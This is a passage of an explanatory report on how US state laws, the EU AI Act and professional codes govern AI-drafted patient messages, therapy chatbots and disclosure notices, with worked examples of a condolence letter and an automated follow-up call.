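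Audits need to look at more than how often clinicians reject or edit drafts. A very low rejection rate may mean that nobody is checking, or that the drafts are good. Biro and colleagues found that physicians can edit a draft and still leave the dangerous part in. In a better audit, a second clinician would read a sample of patients' messages, write down what each one needed, and only then look at the reply. The sample should include replies that clinicians wrote without a draft, because otherwise the clinic can't tell whether the software made replies better or worse. If clinicians miss more with drafts than without, the clinic can assign them fewer messages per hour or turn the drafts off.

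## What laws and professional rules require

A clinic that skips all of these checks may still be within the law. California has come close to writing "augment, not replace" into its statutes, but the duties it enacted are narrower than that principle. Illinois has banned a whole category of automated conversation, and professional bodies mostly offer non-binding guidance.

### California's notice to patients

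California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, is the law most directly relevant to portal messages. It applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to produce written or spoken communications to patients about "patient clinical information". The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030*, defines this as information about a patient's health status, excluding appointments, billing and other clerical matters.

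Any covered communication must include a notice that AI generated it and clear instructions for contacting a human being. The position of the notice depends on the medium.

| Medium | Where the notice must appear |
|---|---|
| Letters, emails and other occasional messages | Prominently at the beginning |
| Continuous online exchanges, such as a chat | Prominently throughout |
| Audio | Spoken at the start and again at the end |
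| Video | Prominently throughout |

A footer on a portal message would not be enough. The notice that Duke's patients liked best would probably not be enough either, because it states that the doctor wrote the message and mentions only "automated tools".

State medical boards deal with physicians who break the rule, and hospitals and clinics face enforcement through their licences. Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024) reported shortly before the law took effect that the boards expected to set up a complaints process but had given no date. A patient who never sees a notice has little reason to complain, so enforcement may depend on staff reporting violations.

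### Whether review should cancel the notice

Neither duty applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the communication. That exempts most of the draft replies described so far, which go out only when somebody presses send. An earlier version of the bill, in LegiScan's *CA AB3030*, targeted such drafts by covering tools that "generate responses for health care providers to communicate with patients" online or by telephone.

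There is a reasonable case for the exemption. One argument is that a doctor makes a draft her own by agreeing with it. The exemption also encourages clinics to review drafts, because they can avoid the notice by having a clinician read the draft.

But the statute doesn't define "read and reviewed". It sets no minimum time and requires no record or other evidence of the review, so a nurse who glances at a draft for three seconds can plausibly claim the exemption. The law lets clinics omit the warning to patients on the basis of a check that often failed in Biro and colleagues' simulation.

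It also produces odd results where nurses and clerical staff share an inbox, as they do at Geisinger. In California, a draft about a patient's symptoms would need a notice if a clerk approved it, but not if a nurse did. The distinction makes sense for medical accuracy but less sense for sympathy, because the patient would be equally mistaken about who chose the words.

The exemption would be easier to defend if it replaced the prominent notice with a short one naming the reviewer, like the notices suggested earlier to guard against deception.

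AB 3030 is still in force. In August 2026, California's legislators passed another law on AI in health care, which described AB 3030's duties as existing law in its preamble and did not change them.

### The ability to judge, without a duty to

The newer law, AB 1979, comes closest to the principle that AI should augment clinicians' judgement rather than replace it. Assembly Member Mia Bonta, who wrote the bill, argued that health care requires compassion and empathy, and that "Technology should assist human clinicians, not replace them," according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment* (2026).

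Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), a health facility, clinic or doctor's office must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider can still exercise independent professional judgement whenever a clinical decision support system informs a patient's care. It may not use AI to perform, on its own, any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals, or to direct unlicensed staff in such functions. A receptionist, for example, could not carry out a nurse's assessment by reading questions and conclusions off a screen.

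Legislators weakened the duty as they amended the bill. The Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses therapists and supported the bill, noted that earlier wording required clinicians to *exercise* independent judgement when they reviewed and approved AI's clinical decisions. The July amendments required only that clinicians retain the *ability* to do so. The amendments also deleted a requirement that no clinical decision rest solely on the software's output. These changes moved the bill from the strong version of the principle described earlier towards the weak one. Under the final text, a nurse would comply if she could have disagreed with a draft, even if she never considered whether she did.

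The law may not cover decisions about empathy. It defines a decision support system as one whose output aids decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. That includes a draft telling a patient to come in this week but not a sentence of sympathy. The law also exempts automated communication "that does not involve the application of professional judgment", such as reminders and updates to health records. It leaves open whether choosing how to comfort someone involves professional judgement, which critics and defenders of automated empathy disagree about.

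Opponents said the bill was too rigid for tools already in wide use and did not distinguish AI that informs a decision from AI that replaces one. They included Epic, whose inbox many clinicians use for AI drafts. The final wording partly addresses the second complaint.

On the day he signed AB 1979, Newsom vetoed a companion bill, AB 2575, that would have protected clinicians from retaliation for overriding decision support software. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports his objection that the state's Labor Commissioner would have had to rule on clinical standards, which are outside that office's expertise. That is a fair point about who should hear such disputes, but the veto leaves a gap. A nurse's ability to judge is protected, but she has no new protection if her manager objects when she discards most of her drafts and falls behind her quota.

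Another law from the same session, SB 503, may reveal faults that no individual nurse could see. It requires developers and the organisations that deploy their systems to identify, document and reduce specified risks of biased impact, and deployers must keep monitoring. A hospital would therefore have a legal reason to check whether a covered drafting tool wrote colder replies to people with limited English.

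### Illinois and AI therapy

Illinois has a much stricter law, but it covers only therapy. The Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act passed unanimously and took effect on 1 August 2025. Its stated purpose, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, is to protect people from unqualified providers, "including unregulated artificial intelligence systems". In *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), the state's licensing department, IDFPR, also presented the law as protecting therapists' jobs. That motive is a reason to examine the case for the ban with some care, though it doesn't make the ban wrong.

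In Illinois, a licensed professional must conduct any therapy offered to the public. The professional may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may generate recommendations and treatment plans only if the professional reviews and approves them.

Therapists can still use AI for support. Baker Botts' *Illinois Enacts First-in-the-Nation Guardrails on AI Therapy* gives scheduling and billing as examples of administrative support. Its examples of supplementary support are keeping records, analysing anonymised data and organising referrals. Before using AI to record or transcribe a session, a therapist must tell the client in writing that AI will be used and for what purpose, and obtain the client's consent. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent.

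According to Bill Sponsor (2025), a site that tracks legislation, the department can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing, depending on the harm and the circumstances, and violators have 60 days to pay. HeplerBroom, a law firm, advises that the Act applies to anyone serving Illinois residents, wherever the provider is based.

Illinois's ban on using AI to detect emotions in therapy is the hardest part of its law to justify. A program that alerts a therapist when a client's messages between sessions start to sound hopeless would augment the therapist's judgement in a very useful way and leave every decision to them. Yet it appears to be illegal because it infers a mental state. A family practice in the state can still scan its portal messages for distress because it isn't providing therapy.

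California nearly enacted a similar law, SB 903, which shared the Illinois Act's name and much of its wording. The bill passed the Senate 40 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 1 (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026). Its text was more permissive than the Illinois Act in several places (GovBuddy, *SB 903*, 2026).

| What AI would do | Illinois | California's SB 903 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|
| Make therapeutic decisions | Not independently | Only with a professional's review and approval |
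| Hold therapeutic conversations | Prohibited | Only with review and approval, or with a federally authorised tool that meets privacy law |
| Recommend treatment | Only with review and approval | Only with review and approval |
| Detect emotions or mental states | Prohibited | Only with review and approval |

SB 903 also addressed the nurse's problem of being blamed for software she didn't choose. If an employer required a therapist to use a tool, the bill would have protected her from discipline for faults outside her control and made the employer responsible for deploying the tool lawfully. Newsom objected to the breadth of the restrictions, including the requirement that a professional directly approve routine screening decisions, and invited legislators to try again.

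### Regulating chatbots without banning them

Utah allows mental health chatbots but regulates them under a 2025 law, HB 452. The supplier must tell users that the chatbot is AI before they first use it, again if they return after more than seven days, and whenever they ask. The law restricts the sale and sharing of what users disclose, and suppliers may not use that information to target advertising at those users. A supplier that documents its safety practices and files its policy with the state can use this as a defence against some claims.

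Utah's approach fits the evidence on over-disclosure better than that on attachment. Its limits on data protect people regardless of how they feel about the chatbot, but its repeated notices that the chatbot is a machine will do little for attached users who already know this.

California's notice requirements for companion chatbots have the same weakness, because a notice can't prevent young users from becoming dependent. Under SB 243, an operator who knows that a user is a minor must disclose that the chatbot is AI and, every three hours, remind the user that it isn't human and encourage a break, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. A 2026 law, SB 1119, adds independent child safety audits and lets a child who suffers actual harm sue, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). An audit could at least examine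 whether young users become dependent.

AB 1979 offers patients of any age some protection for what they reveal. From January, a company that markets a chatbot for managing health information or treating a condition will have to meet the same confidentiality standards as a health care provider. The protected information includes what the software infers as well as what the patient types, such as a guess that she is depressed. This requirement doesn't apply to a general-purpose chatbot that its maker doesn't market for health, even if people tell it the same things.

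AB 489, a California law in force since January 2026, bans AI that misleads patients into thinking they are dealing with licensed health professionals, according to the California Medical Association, which sponsored it. It covers advertising as well as what the system tells users. A company selling AI "nurses" would have trouble defending that word in California. But the law does not cover claims about feelings, so a chatbot can comply with it and still tell a patient that it has been worrying about her.

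### Talking machines and emotion recognition in Europe

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires suppliers to design AI systems meant to interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. An organisation that uses emotion recognition must also inform the people exposed to it. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for both duties, and neither has an exemption for medicine.

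In the Act, "emotion recognition" covers only systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. That would include a telephone system that detects distress in a patient's tone, but not software that picks out "I haven't slept" from a typed message. The patient might reasonably find the two equally intrusive, so a hospital would do well to mention both.

Since February 2025, the Act has also banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A hospital is a workplace, so its managers can't use voice analysis to score how warm nurses sound on the phone. The Act classes other uses as high-risk and attaches further duties to them, including human oversight. Those duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

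A draft that a doctor reads and sends probably needs no notice under Article 50, because the patient is corresponding with the doctor. The Act's rule on AI-written text published to inform the public explicitly exempts text that a human has reviewed from disclosure, but only if a person or organisation also holds editorial responsibility. AB 3030 would be stronger if it let a clinic drop the notice only when a named clinician had also accepted responsibility for the reply.

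### Whether strict rules cut access

People who oppose bans point to those who have no therapist. Half of Americans with mental health problems get no care, most often because they can't afford it, according to surveys cited by The Hastings Center. Nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few providers, according to the office of Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 903. A chatbot is cheap, works at night and can speak many languages. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1979* (2026) also accepts that AI may expand care in remote and underserved areas.

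Strict rules may also restrict the wrong products. An Illinois clinic couldn't offer its clients Therabot, even with the close supervision it had at Dartmouth, because the chatbot talks to them therapeutically. The same clients can still describe their depression to a general-purpose chatbot that has never claimed to offer therapy and that no clinician monitors. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reports that Newsom had a related concern when he vetoed a 2025 bill on children's use of chatbots, which was that its restrictions were broad enough to amount to an unintended ban.

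The usual reply is that access is worth having only if the care works. The Hastings Center says there are too few rigorous studies to tell whether wider access to mental health chatbots would do good overall, and notes that some chatbots have missed or encouraged suicidal thoughts. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026) refers to "tragic outcomes" among people who took therapeutic advice from companion chatbots. Defenders of the Illinois Act can add that it does not restrict self-help materials, peer support or religious counselling, so people without a therapist keep those options.

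This reply justifies demanding evidence, but a permanent ban makes no allowance for later evidence. SB 903 handled this better by exempting tools that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved or cleared. The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a condition, and generally does not regulate products that only promote wellbeing. It had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health when its advisers met to discuss the subject in November 2025. The exception would therefore have helped few patients at first, but it would have given developers a reason to run trials. Under the Illinois Act, even an excellent trial cannot lift the ban unless legislators amend the law.

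A legislature could learn more by comparing how many people sought and received help in Illinois and in neighbouring states before and after August 2025. It would need to count people who turned to general chatbots, since a ban is most likely to have changed where they sought help.

### Professional codes and technical standards

Doctors' organisations adopted the language of augmentation before LLMs were used to draft replies to patients. In its 2019 statement, the World Medical Association preferred "augmented intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" because such systems are meant to work alongside human decision-making. The American Medical Association uses the same term to stress that AI should assist people. The term does little to ensure that clinicians use their own judgement, since a vendor can still call a drafting tool "augmented intelligence" when a nurse approves its drafts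 without thinking.

Under the American Medical Association's 2023 principles, software should not produce communications on a physician's behalf without that physician's consent and final review, and AI-generated health content should carry a disclosure. Morgan Lewis describes California's AB 3030 as consistent with these principles, but the association asks for both review and disclosure, while the California law doesn't require disclosure if the communication has been reviewed.

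In a 2025 health advisory, the American Psychological Association warned patients not to use generative chatbots and wellness apps as substitutes for a qualified professional. This is sound advice for people who have a choice. The World Health Organization writes its guidance mainly for governments, developers and health services. Under its 2021 principles, people should remain in control of health systems and medical decisions. In its 2024 guidance on large AI models, it applies these principles to generative systems and warns about automation bias.

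IEEE 7014, a 2024 standard from an international engineering body, deals with simulated feeling more closely than the other documents do. It sets out ethical practices for designing and using systems with "emulated empathy", which include those that identify, respond to or simulate emotions. Compliance is voluntary, but a hospital can make it binding on a supplier by writing it into the contract. The hospital could also add specific terms, such as a ban on software claiming to be worried.

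### A condolence letter and a follow-up call

Suppose a longtime patient of a Californian practice dies. Software drafts a condolence letter to his widow, which his doctor reads and signs unchanged. AB 3030 requires no notice, because the doctor has reviewed the letter. It probably wouldn't apply anyway, since a letter that only expresses sorrow contains nothing about a patient's health status. AB 1979 doesn't cover the letter either, because the draft informs no decision about diagnosis, treatment or timing. In Europe, the duty to tell people they are interacting with an AI system wouldn't apply, because the widow would not be interacting with one directly.

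Legislators wrote the law with medical information in mind, so it gives the widow the least protection with condolence letters, where she may care most about who wrote them. The practice has to make its own rule, and the simplest is that doctors write these letters themselves, even if they are short.

But if the widow is also a patient, the letter discusses her insomnia, and the office manager approves it, the letter must open with a prominent notice that AI generated it. Few practices would want to send a condolence letter that begins that way, so the requirement might persuade them to ask the doctor to write it.

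An automated call like Linda's to Albert has to meet more rules. In California, the system must say at the start and end of the call that it is AI, and explain how to reach a human. The exemption for review can't sensibly apply, because nobody reads the words before Albert hears them. The system must not imply that he is talking to a licensed nurse. From January 2027 it can probably still remind him to take his tablets and ask set questions about his weight. If he says he has become breathless at night, a licensed professional very likely has to decide whether this can wait until Monday, so the hospital needs someone available to take over the call.

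If Albert then says that he sees no point in going on, an Illinois hospital has a harder problem, because a reply meant to treat his despair could count as therapy, which the software is not allowed to provide. Passing him to a crisis worker at once would be lawful and better care. In Europe, a hospital would have to tell him if the system was analysing his voice for signs of emotion.

California's laws on notices, licences and clinical judgement would still allow Linda to tell Albert, "I'm relieved you're back home." If the hospital thinks that sentence is dishonest, it will have to ask the supplier to remove it.
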